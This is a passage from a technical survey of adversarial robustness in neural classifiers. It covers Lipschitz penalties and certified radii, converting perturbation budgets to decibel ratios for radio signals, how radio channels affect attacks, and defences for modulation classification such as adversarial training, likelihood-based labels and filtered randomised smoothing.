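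When classes are separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, as the first section noted. One such classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. The distance from an input to each class is 1-Lipschitz, so moving the input by 0.031 changes that distance by at most 0.031. If an image starts at distance 0 from its own class and 0.21 from the nearest other class, then after the move it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.179 from any other, so the prediction stays correct.

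To do as well on new images, the classifier would have to be built from the locations of every possible image of each class. If it is built from the training images alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does poorly on photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that do not make networks smooth enough around the data or that generalise badly.

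Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images also limit this reply. Two photographs of different classes may be far apart even though an artificial image close to one of them already looks like the other class to a person. Measuring distances between photographs cannot detect such cases. These images cap measured accuracy under attack, but they do not by themselves make a robust classifier misclassify ordinary photographs.

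Béthune and colleagues dispute a separate claim, that smooth networks must be less accurate. They use the rescaling argument from the first section to deny that a small Lipschitz constant limits a network to simple decision boundaries. In their view, the loss function sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. A loss that favors large margins moves the boundary away from typical images, but the network then fits fewer of the difficult ones than it would under a loss that permits small margins.

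Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this view. Their two-billion-parameter design had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Both networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the constant cannot explain the difference. Béthune and colleagues' reply does not affect Tsipras and colleagues' argument, though, because on data like those in the example, the choice between weak and strong values would be the same for a 1-Lipschitz network as for any other classifier.

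### Adding a Lipschitz penalty to adversarial training

Designers do not have to choose between smoothness and adversarial training. Araujo and colleagues add two penalties to the adversarial loss, one on the size of the weights and one equal to

λ × (the sum of log Lᵢ over the convolutional layers)

where Lᵢ is an estimate of each layer's Lipschitz constant. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the penalty pushes down the usual bound on the constant of the whole network.

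They estimate each Lᵢ by evaluating a formula for the convolution on a small grid of frequencies. For a small convolution, this took about 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 milliseconds for ten steps of power iteration. The grid can miss the formula's highest value, and the estimates were on average 1% to 2% below the true values. That is accurate enough for a penalty, but a certificate would need a correction for the underestimate.

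The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, so the ℓ2 attacks in the table are of a type not used in training.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.4% | 42.6% | 47.7% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, with penalty from power iteration | 78.8% | 43.4% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial, with penalty from the frequency grid | 80.8% | 45.7% | 54.7% | 43.8% |

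The better version of the penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points under the familiar ℓ∞ attack and by 10.4 under the larger ℓ2 attack. The gain was probably larger under ℓ2 because the penalty limits how much each layer can stretch an ℓ2 distance in any direction, while the training attacks stay within the ℓ∞ cube. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 5.6 points, so part of the improvement may reflect a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

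On ImageNet, by contrast, the penalty raised ordinary accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9%. It also raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.031 from 11.8% to 12.3%, and accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of norm 3 from 9.9% to 12.9%. As on CIFAR-10, the benefit was larger against the unfamiliar ℓ2 norm.

Araujo and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 200-step attacks and restarted the ℓ∞ attack ten times. All the attacks used gradients, so an attack without gradients would have been a useful check for gradient masking. The penalty did reduce the network's actual sensitivity, as measured by the norm of its Jacobian on test images, and combining the penalty with adversarial training reduced the norm further.

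### Attacks of a kind not seen in training

Adversarial training exposes a network to perturbations within a chosen budget, but an attacker may use others. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, compared the examples that an ℓ2 attack found before and after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Most of the examples found after training lay outside the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but at the same ℓ2 distance from the original image as before. The attack had concentrated more of the change in fewer input values.

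Adversarial training against attacks in one norm can also protect against attacks in another, but the degree of protection varies and is not guaranteed. In Araujo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, ℓ∞ training alone raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of norm 0.8 from zero to 33.4%.

Attacks that change only a few pixels are much harder to resist. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that can change any 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels by any amount. Several attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations to less than 10%, and the strongest did the same to a network trained on ℓ2 perturbations. A network trained on attacks of this kind still classified about a third of the images correctly.

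A smoothness guarantee would not help much here either. Changing all three colour values of 20 pixels from one extreme to the other gives an ℓ2 norm of about 7.7, more than 50 times the usual test radius for Lipschitz networks. People can usually still recognise the object, because the other 98% of the image is unchanged. A small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm therefore covers only some of the changes that should not affect the answer, and a defence built around it leaves the classifier vulnerable to others.

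## What counts as a small change in a signal

The budgets used on images assume that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A radio signal has no such fixed range, because its strength at the receiver depends on the transmitter's power, the distance and the amplifiers in between. A perturbation with a norm of 0.5 may be tiny compared with one recorded signal and stronger than another. Engineers therefore state a perturbation's size relative to the signal, as a ratio in decibels, and a certified radius means little for signals until it is converted to that ratio.

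### I/Q samples

A transmitter encodes data on a radio wave by changing the wave's amplitude, phase or frequency. The receiver compares the incoming wave with a reference wave and records two numbers at each moment. The in-phase value, I, measures the part of the wave that is in step with the reference, and the quadrature value, Q, measures the part that is a quarter of a cycle out of step. If I and Q are the coordinates of a point in a plane, the point's distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and its angle is the phase.

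A classifier usually receives a short window of these pairs. In RML2016.10a, a widely used collection of simulated radio signals, each window has 128 pairs, or 256 numbers. The task is to recognise which of 11 modulation schemes produced it. Many digital schemes transmit points from a constellation, a fixed pattern in the I/Q plane. BPSK has two opposite points, QPSK has four, and QAM16 and QAM64 have square grids of 16 and 64 points.

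### From a certified radius to decibels

A power ratio in decibels is 10 times its base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power and 20 dB is a factor of 100. Three ratios matter here:

- signal-to-noise ratio (SNR): the signal's power divided by the noise power
- perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR): the perturbation's power divided by the signal's
- perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR): the perturbation's power divided by the noise power

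*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) proposed the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) for attacks on radio classifiers. In decibels, PNR = PSR + SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Some papers instead report the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), which in decibels is the PSR with the opposite sign.

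People don't view radio signals the way they view photographs, so "imperceptible" needs another meaning. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise, meaning a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of 0 dB or less. At 0 dB, their attack caused 100% misclassification at all three noise levels they plotted. The attacker knew the network and the exact input.

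The squared ℓ2 norm of a window is its energy, so the ℓ2 norm suits radio well. A certified radius R at a window x corresponds to a PSR of

10 log₁₀(R² / ‖x‖²) = 20 log₁₀(R / ‖x‖)

For a window of norm 1, a radius of 0.1 is −20 dB relative to the signal, so the certificate covers every perturbation with up to 1% of the signal's energy. A radius of 0.0032 is about −50 dB, or a hundred-thousandth of the signal's energy. If the SNR is 10 dB, the corresponding PNRs are −10 dB and −40 dB. The larger radius therefore covers only perturbations with up to a tenth of the noise energy, which is well short of Sadeghi and Larsson's limit.

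Image budgets do not carry over to signals, as the same formula shows. If a CIFAR-10 image has a root-mean-square value of 0.5, its norm is about 28. The usual test radius for Lipschitz networks, 36/255, then gives a PSR of −46 dB, and changing every value by 8/255 gives −24 dB. A radio window of norm 1 with 256 values has a root-mean-square value of only 0.0625. Changing every value by 8/255 would alter a typical value by half and give a PSR of −6 dB, meaning that the change has a quarter of the signal's energy.

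### Budgets that follow the signal's energy

*SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) argues for setting the perturbation budget relative to each signal's energy rather than fixing it, because relative size better reflects how noticeable a perturbation is. A fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is −20 dB relative to a window of norm 1, but 0 dB relative to a window of norm 0.1, which lets the attacker add a perturbation as strong as the signal. A test with a fixed budget would therefore mix trivial attacks on strong signals with overwhelming ones on weak signals.

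A relative budget can be combined with either norm. Maroto and colleagues use ℓ∞ attacks and set the limit on each value from the SPR. At an SPR of 20 dB, all values can change at once by up to a tenth of the signal's root-mean-square value.

However, whether a relative budget is harmless depends on the modulation scheme. Maroto and colleagues found that a perturbation at an SPR of 20 dB can turn QAM16 into QAM64 or the reverse, so no defence could do better than chance on these two classes. This is possible because the two constellations lie close together. When both are scaled to an average power of 1, each coordinate of a QAM16 point is ±0.32 or ±0.95, and each coordinate of a QAM64 point is ±0.15, ±0.46, ±0.77 or ±1.08. Moving every QAM16 point halfway to the nearest QAM64 point, where it is equally close to both patterns, takes an SPR of about 20 dB. Moving BPSK points halfway to QPSK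 points on the diagonals takes an SPR of about 8 dB, or 15 times as much perturbation energy. Maroto and colleagues suggest that future tests could give each modulation its own budget.

### When the receiver rescales the signal

Many receivers rescale a signal before classifying it. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if any processing step in front of a certified classifier has a Lipschitz constant of L, a certified radius of R after the step guarantees a radius of R/L before it. In the simplest case, the step is a fixed gain, which changes the absolute radius but not the PSR. Suppose that a window arrives with norm 0.01 and the receiver multiplies it by 100. A radius of 0.1 after rescaling then corresponds to 0.001 at the antenna, and the PSR is −20 dB in both places.

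If the receiver divides each window by its own norm, the perturbation also affects the gain, which changes the calculation slightly. All rescaled windows have norm 1, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between them. A perturbation that just makes the signal louder therefore has no effect. In the worst case, a perturbation with 0.0999 times the signal's norm moves the rescaled window by 0.1, so the guarantee falls negligibly, from 0.1 to 0.0999 of the signal's norm.

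Noise matters more because the receiver rescales signal and noise together. At an SNR of 0 dB, half of the window's energy is noise. A radius of −20 dB relative to the whole window is then −17 dB relative to the signal alone, so a tester has to state whether the ratio is relative to the window or to the signal.

Other processing can make the decibel figures impossible to compare. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each signal into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and adds the perturbation to the spectrogram. The PSR of that perturbation does not give the power an attacker would need to transmit.

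### What the radio channel does to a perturbation

An attacker with access to a signal file can change each number exactly, but one with a transmitter controls only what leaves the antenna. Radio waves reach the receiver along several paths and strengthen or weaken each other, an effect called fading. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) models the channel as multiplying each I/Q value of the perturbation by its own complex number, which changes the value's size and rotates it in the plane.

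The rotation can ruin an attack even if the perturbation loses no power. Suppose the perturbation points in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the channel rotates all its values by 90 degrees, the perturbation arrives perpendicular to that direction and, to a first approximation, no longer changes the margin. If the channel rotates them by 180 degrees, the perturbation raises the margin.

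An attacker who knows the channel can compensate by multiplying each value of the perturbation by the channel's factor. Dividing by the factor wastes power on the values that the channel weakens most. Suppose two values have channel factors of 1 and 0.1, and raising either one at the receiver does equal damage. With a total energy of 1, dividing delivers about 0.1 to each value, or 0.2 in total, while multiplying delivers 0.995 and 0.01, about five times as much. If the factors are complex, the attacker multiplies by the complex conjugate, which also cancels the rotation. Kim and colleagues' best attacks work this way.

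In their simulations, an attack that ignored the channel had almost no effect when the perturbation was weak compared with the noise. An attack designed for one receiver did not fool a second receiver with a different channel. Attackers who knew only the channel's statistics did worse than those who knew the channel itself, and exact knowledge of the channel helped more than exact knowledge of the signal. All these attackers were perfectly synchronised with the transmitter, which is hard to achieve in practice.

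Noise alone weakens an attack less. Maroto and colleagues compared perturbations added directly at the classifier with perturbations that first pass through a noisy channel. Their undefended ResNet classified 60.8% of signals correctly without an attack. Under an attack at an SPR of 20 dB, its accuracy fell to 17.7% when the perturbation was added directly and to 25.1% when channel noise at an SNR of 20 dB was added after the perturbation.

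### Timing and frequency errors

A perturbation tailored to one window also has to arrive at the right moment. Ma and colleagues studied this problem with recordings of LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors. Each packet begins with eight identical pulses, each about a millisecond long. Their simulated attacker listens to the first two to find the timing, and the attack begins up to a millisecond later, so it misses two or three of the eight pulses. This attack did better than one with random timing but worse than one that covered the whole packet, though more power made up most of the difference.

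Universal perturbations, which an attacker designs to work on many signals, depend less on timing. Sadeghi and Larsson found that shifting their perturbation in time by a random amount hardly reduced the damage. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020) treats a random delay of up to eight samples, the length of one transmitted symbol, as an ordinary channel effect that an attack has to withstand.

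Even a frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate rotates the last sample of a 128-sample window by about 46 degrees relative to the first. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019), an error of this size raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by about 10%, although the classifier had learned to tolerate errors ten times as large.

### Measurements with real radios

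The first over-the-air tests on modulation classifiers found a much smaller loss than Kim and colleagues' simulations. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) placed two radios between 4 and 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over this range, but accuracy on both clean and attacked signals changed by less than 1%.

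The main reason is probably that one radio sent the signal and the perturbation together, so both passed through the same channel and their ratio stayed the same. In another test, a separate radio sent the perturbation without synchronisation, and the attack was moderately less effective. These were favourable conditions, with short distances and a cable that linked the radios' clocks to prevent frequency errors.

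Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *SATversary*, attacked a system that recognises satellite transmitters by small imperfections in their signals. They connected real radios through a channel emulator, which reproduces fading and weakening. A jamming signal at about −40 to −30 dB made the system reject half of the genuine messages, even when its phase did not match that of the messages. Ordinary noise had the same effect only at about −3 dB. The type of channel made little difference to the jamming.

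Fading did stop their attempts to imitate a satellite. They measured success by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts false messages as often as it rejects genuine ones. Training the attack raised this rate from 26% to 40% in a clear channel, but it stayed between 26% and 27% in the worst channel. Distortion plausibly harms imitation more than jamming, because imitation has to reach a particular target, while jamming only has to push a signal away from its usual region in any direction.

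Research from late 2026 still relies heavily on simulation. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) simulates fading, timing errors and imperfect channel knowledge, and finds that they can weaken an attack without eliminating it. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) adds perturbations directly at the receiver's antennas, and presents the results as a weakness of the receiver model rather than a feasible over-the-air attack. By contrast, *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports real-time transmissions in Wi-Fi sensing.

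Across these results, the protection that the channel gives a classifier ranges from almost none to almost complete. It depends on what the attacker knows, whether the perturbation travels the same path as the signal, and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer.

A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it applies to the signal the classifier receives. It holds under fading, and even against an attacker who knows the channel perfectly, as long as the received perturbation stays within the radius. But it does not limit the attacker's power. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance. An attacker with the same power and antenna as the legitimate transmitter would have to be ten times as far away for the perturbation to arrive at −20 dB, and 316 times as far for −50 dB.

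### Shifts and rotations

The ℓ2 norm measures a perturbation's energy, but it can be a poor measure of whether the signal still means the same thing. The table compares four changes to a window of norm 1 with a certified radius of 0.1.

| Change | ℓ2 norm | PSR | Correct class | Within the radius? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the phase by 5 degrees | 0.087 | −21 dB | Same | Yes |
| Rotating the phase by 90 degrees | 1.41 | 3 dB | Same | No |
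| Shifting the window to an uncorrelated part of the signal | 1.41 | 3 dB | Same | No |
| Moving QAM16 points halfway to QAM64 points | 0.098 | −20 dB | Unclear | Yes |

A receiver's reference wave rarely has the same phase as the transmitter's, so the whole constellation usually arrives rotated. BPSK remains BPSK at any angle. Sandler and colleagues relied on this when they trained their classifier on randomly rotated signals with unchanged labels, which they found crucial for recognising real transmissions. Yet rotating a window x by an angle φ changes it by

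2 sin(φ/2) ‖x‖

For a window of norm 1, rotating the signal by a half turn produces a change of norm 2, which has four times the signal's energy. A certified radius of 0.1 covers rotations of up to 5.7 degrees, and a radius of 0.0032 covers only those up to 0.18 degrees.

The certificate gives no information beyond those angles, so the classifier may handle every rotation correctly or fail at 6 degrees. A tester can cover the remaining angles by certifying several rotated copies of the window. If 32 evenly spaced copies all receive the same class and a radius of at least 0.1, their certified regions cover the full circle. With a radius of 0.0032, this would take 982 copies.

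Time shifts cause a similar problem. If a window and its shifted version both have norm 1 and their correlation is ρ, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − ρ). A radius of 0.1 covers the shift only if ρ is at least 0.995. A wave that repeats every eight samples reverses its sign after a shift of four, which gives the maximum distance of 2 even though the wave has the same shape. Such shifts are small under time-warping distances, which researchers use for some other kinds of signal.

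Shifting or rotating a perturbation does not change its norm, so a certificate that covers one perturbation also covers every shifted or rotated version of it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adjusting the timing.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. A larger certified radius is useful only while the correct answer stays the same, but a radius of 0.1 around a QAM16 window guarantees the answer "QAM16" even after a change that makes the signal just as close to QAM64. Some images in the previous section had the same problem, when a permitted perturbation changed what people saw.

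### Perturbations that nobody can transmit

The ℓ2 ball also contains many perturbations that no attacker could deliver. A receiver's filters remove most energy outside the signal's frequency band, and an attacker cannot alter samples that arrived before the attack began. To tailor a perturbation to one packet, the attacker must know the packet before it is complete. Smailes and colleagues filtered their jamming signals to exclude unrealistic wideband interference, and warned that the receiver's filters might still remove some of the short bursts their method produced.

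A certificate covers these impossible perturbations along with the possible ones, so it remains valid, but its radius may be smaller than necessary. Suppose a filter passes a quarter of all frequencies unchanged and blocks the rest, and the classifier has a certified radius of 0.1 after the filter. By Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' rule, the radius before the filter is also at least 0.1. But a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies loses three quarters of its energy in the filter, which halves its norm, so the guarantee covers it up to a norm of 0.2.

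Filtering does not remove the threat, because an attacker can concentrate the perturbation in the signal's own band, as Smailes and colleagues did in their successful jamming attacks. Even if the attacker doesn't adapt, a filter can weaken the attack only slightly more than it weakens the signal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that a low-pass filter reduced the attack's energy by an average of 2.5 dB and the clean signal's by 1.9 dB.

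An attack on a signal file proves that the classifier has a decision boundary near that signal, but not that anyone could change a transmitted signal enough to cross it. To show that someone could, a tester has to limit the attack to signals a transmitter can send and measure the signal that arrives at the receiver.

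## Radio modulation classification: smoothing and adversarial training compared

Regulators can use modulation classifiers to monitor the radio spectrum, and eavesdroppers can use them to find out how to decode a message. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, describe a military case in which a transmitter adds a small perturbation to its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier picks the wrong modulation scheme. Because the transmitter is the attacker, it knows the signal exactly and has no trouble with timing, so it avoids many of the obstacles described in the previous section.

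### The RadioML data

Most experiments below use RML2016.10a, the simulated dataset of 220,000 windows from the previous section. Eight of its 11 schemes are digital: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, PAM4, QAM16, QAM64, CPFSK and GFSK. The other three, AM-DSB, AM-SSB and WBFM, are analogue and resemble ordinary AM and FM radio. Each scheme has 1,000 windows at each of 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs), from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB.

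At half of these levels, the noise is stronger than the signal. A classifier that was perfect at 0 dB and above but guessed at random below that would average about 55% accuracy. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of SNRs it covers, and the studies in this section use different ranges.

A later dataset, RML2018.01a, is harder. It has 24 schemes, windows of 1,024 pairs, and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB.

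### Adversarial training

In SafeAMC, Maroto and colleagues trained classifiers on seven-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit and tested them on 20-step attacks. The table gives their results on RML2018.01a, averaged over all SNRs. The attack strengths are perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs), so −15 dB is the strongest attack.

| Network and training | No attack | −25 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
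| Small network, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Small network, trained at −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Small network, trained at −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, trained at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet, trained at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Adversarial training at −20 dB nearly doubled the ResNet's accuracy under an attack of the same strength, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 24.7 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. Training on stronger attacks helped the small network resist them, but made the ResNet less accurate in every test, even against the stronger attack. Maroto and colleagues attribute the ResNet's decline to overfitting.

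On RML2016.10a, at SNRs of 0 dB and above, attacks on the ordinary network mostly pushed signals towards schemes with similar constellations, such as BPSK towards PAM4, which has four points on a line. Adversarial training corrected much of this. However, the adversarially trained network could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64, even without an attack, and labelled both as the same scheme.

The training method causes this failure. At −20 dB, an attack can turn a QAM16 signal into a QAM64 signal or the reverse, so the network is trained on nearly identical signals with different labels. No network can fit both labels, so failing to separate the two schemes is a reasonable outcome.

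There is also some evidence that adversarial training teaches the network better features. Maroto and colleagues computed perturbations meant to make a network classify a signal as BPSK. For an adversarially trained network, these moved a QPSK signal's points towards the two BPSK points, as the theoretically best attack would. For an ordinary network, they moved the points less in that direction. Even so, the ordinary network misclassified the signal and the adversarially trained one did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of plots of a few signals.

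### Labels that allow for doubt

For simulated signals, one can calculate how uncertain a classifier should be. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) replaces the usual training labels with probabilities calculated this way.

If the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the likelihood of a scheme M with |M| constellation points is, up to a constant factor,

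∏ₜ (1/|M|) Σⱼ exp(−‖rₜ − sⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

rₜ is the t-th received symbol and sⱼ is the j-th constellation point. The formula averages over the constellation points because which one was sent is unknown, then multiplies these averages across the symbols in the window. Dividing each scheme's likelihood by the sum of all the schemes' likelihoods gives its probability. The paper uses logarithms of the likelihoods in this division, presumably a misprint, since that would rank the schemes in the wrong order when the logarithms are negative.

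Suppose the candidates are BPSK, with points at −1 and 1, and PAM4, with points at ±0.45 and ±1.34. A symbol arrives at exactly 1. With σ = 0.2, the probability of BPSK is 89%. With σ = 0.5, it is only 60%, because noise could easily have moved a PAM4 point there. An ordinary label would be 100% in both cases and would train the network to be more confident than the evidence justifies. With ten symbols at 1, the probability rises to 98% even at σ = 0.5.

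The calculation requires the exact noise level and channel, which a receiver in the field does not have. Maroto and colleagues therefore use it only to label the training signals, which they simulate. In adversarial training they recalculate the label after each attack, treating the perturbation as a little extra noise. If an attack makes a QAM16 signal look like QAM64, the label changes too, which removes the contradiction described above.

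They tested the method on their own simulated signals, which covered 20 modulation schemes and, in the first experiment, SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. The formula does not apply to six schemes, so these kept their ordinary labels. The attack was seven-step PGD at a PSR of −20 dB.

| Channel | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Ordinary | 85.87% | 19.51% |
| Noise only | Ordinary, calculated labels | 86.59% | 27.30% |
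| Noise only | Adversarial | 57.36% | 54.71% |
| Noise only | Adversarial, doubtful signals removed | 64.50% | 58.44% |
| Noise only | Adversarial, calculated labels | 67.01% | 59.44% |
| Noise and fading | Adversarial | 50.74% | 47.15% |
| Noise and fading | Adversarial, calculated labels | 54.10% | 46.94% |

With noise only, the calculated labels restored about a third of the ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training, and also improved accuracy under attack. Most of that benefit came from correcting labels that the noise had made wrong, since removing those signals did nearly as well. With fading, the labels improved only ordinary accuracy. The formula cannot account for fading, so Maroto and colleagues had to calculate the labels from a version of each signal without it. The attack used only seven steps, and a longer one might lower all the figures.

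Liang, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Automatic Modulation Classification with Fuzzy Regularization*, take nearly the opposite approach and penalise doubt. They noticed that for about a quarter of training signals, the two highest predicted probabilities differed by less than 0.3. Their penalty grows as the top few probabilities become more alike. For the top two, a and b, it depends on

((a − b) / (a + b))²

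which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when b is zero. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.42 give 0.001, and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.07 give 0.70. The full penalty combines this measure over a batch of signals through a log-normal curve, chosen so that its gradient fades as the predictions become clearer.

Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points in tests with five networks and three RadioML datasets at SNRs of 0 dB and above. The paper also claims better robustness, but it tested this with white noise, not adversarial attacks. The noise had a standard deviation of 20%, 40% or 60% of the signal's own. The largest gain was from 59.02% to 74.31%, on RML2016.10b with the strongest noise, and most of the others were a few points at most. White noise at 60% has a PSR of about −4 dB, far stronger than the attacks above, but random noise is a poor test of the worst case.

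There are also reasons to doubt that the penalty would help against attacks. A network can reduce the penalty just by scaling up its scores, which does not move the decision boundary. And where two modulation schemes are almost equally likely, probabilities of 0.45 and 0.42 may be correct.

### Noise, label smoothing and rejection

Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training signals of VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network that several of these studies use. They made ten noisy copies of each RML2016.10a window and tested the network at an SNR of 10 dB. With noise of σ = 0.001 or 0.005, the network was more accurate than the original at every attack strength. Larger noise made it less accurate. The network has more weights than there are training signals, so a little noise probably also helped by providing more varied data.

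They then ran the network on 20 noisy copies of each attacked window, with σ = 0.001. For one QAM64 signal that the attack had caused to be misclassified as 8PSK, the network classified all 20 copies as QAM64. For another, misclassified as QAM16, it classified 14 copies as QAM64 and 6 as QAM16. Twenty fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the classifier abstained.

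Kim and colleagues call this a certified defence, but they report no certified radius or certified accuracy. Even if all 20 votes agree, the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of only about 0.0011 at 95% confidence. For a window of norm 1, a perturbation of that size has about a millionth of the signal's energy (a PSR of −59 dB).

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues combine training noise with label smoothing and add the option to reject signals. A second classifier, a support vector machine, takes the network's last internal values and gives each modulation scheme a score. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal as a suspected attack. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly.

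With noise and label smoothing, the average estimated ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary rose from 0.00113 to 0.00167, which means the system could withstand an attack 3.4 dB stronger. The distance was estimated from the ratio of the margin to its gradient.

They computed each attack through the whole system, as a single step along the gradient with a limit on its ℓ2 norm. An attack had to avoid rejection to succeed. The table shows six of the nine schemes they report, at an SNR of 10 dB.

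| Scheme | Undefended, −20 dB | Defended, −20 dB | Undefended, −10 dB | Defended, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QAM64 | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The figures for the defended system count a rejected attack as a success, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. This is partly justified for an eavesdropper, because a rejection saves a futile attempt at decoding, but it also leaves the modulation hidden, as the attacker wanted. Because the figures combine rejections with correct answers, they don't show how often the system identified the modulation of an attacked signal.

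In a follow-up, *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) replace the noise with adversarial training that gives each signal its own perturbation budget. The budget grows only while the network still classifies the attacked signal correctly, and signals with larger budgets get softer labels. This suits schemes such as QAM16, which tolerate less perturbation than BPSK. They tested the defence with multi-step attacks computed through the entire system and report that it outperformed their earlier one.

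### Filtered randomised smoothing

To find a property of radio signals that smoothing could exploit, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split RML2016.10a windows into 128 frequency components. At an SNR of 18 dB, clean signals had most of their energy in components below number 15. The perturbations from one-step and PGD attacks were spread over a much wider range. A low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies, should therefore remove more of the attack than of the signal.

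They chose a second-order Butterworth filter, whose power gain at component k is

G₀² / (1 + (k/k_c)⁴)

where G₀ is the gain at zero frequency and k_c the cut-off. A low cut-off removes information that the classifier needs, and a high one lets the attack through. They settled on 20. With G₀ = 1, half the energy then survives at component 20 and only a seventeenth at component 40. Training the classifier on filtered signals worked better than adding the filter afterwards.

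The filter removed about 90% of the energy of AM-SSB signals but only half the energy of the attacks on them, so it made those attacks stronger relative to the signals. Across the other schemes, it weakened signals by an average of 1.2 dB and attacks by 2.4 dB, an advantage of little more than 1 dB.

#### Noise before or after the filter

The defence can add the smoothing noise before or after filtering, and the order affects the certificate.

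If the noise is added before filtering, the filter and the network together act as the base classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the formula for the radius stays the same. The filter also removes much of the smoothing noise. With a cut-off of 20, only about a third of white noise gets through, so the network has an easier task while the radius is still calculated with the full σ.

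If the filter comes before smoothing, smoothing certifies a radius R around the filtered signal. By the rule from the previous section, the certified radius at the input is then R/L, where L is the filter's Lipschitz constant.

For a linear filter, L is the largest gain at any frequency. Filtering x + δ and subtracting the filtered x leaves only the filtered δ, so the signal itself does not matter. Let Dₖ be the perturbation's component at frequency k and Hₖ the filter's gain there. Up to a constant, the energy before filtering is the sum of |Dₖ|², and the energy afterwards is

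Σₖ |Hₖ|² |Dₖ|² ≤ (max |Hₖ|)² × Σₖ |Dₖ|²

The two sides are equal when the perturbation is a pure tone at the frequency where the gain is highest, so no smaller L is valid. A filter with a gain of 1.5 at just one frequency has L = 1.5 and reduces a radius of 0.1 to 0.067, even if it blocks nearly all other frequencies.

A Butterworth filter has its highest gain at zero frequency, so L = G₀. This is normally 1, so filtering first leaves the radius unchanged. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues remark that a smaller L gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. For example, setting G₀ = 0.5 doubles the radius, but it also halves the signal while the noise stays the same. Doubling σ would have the same effect.

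#### How large the certificates are

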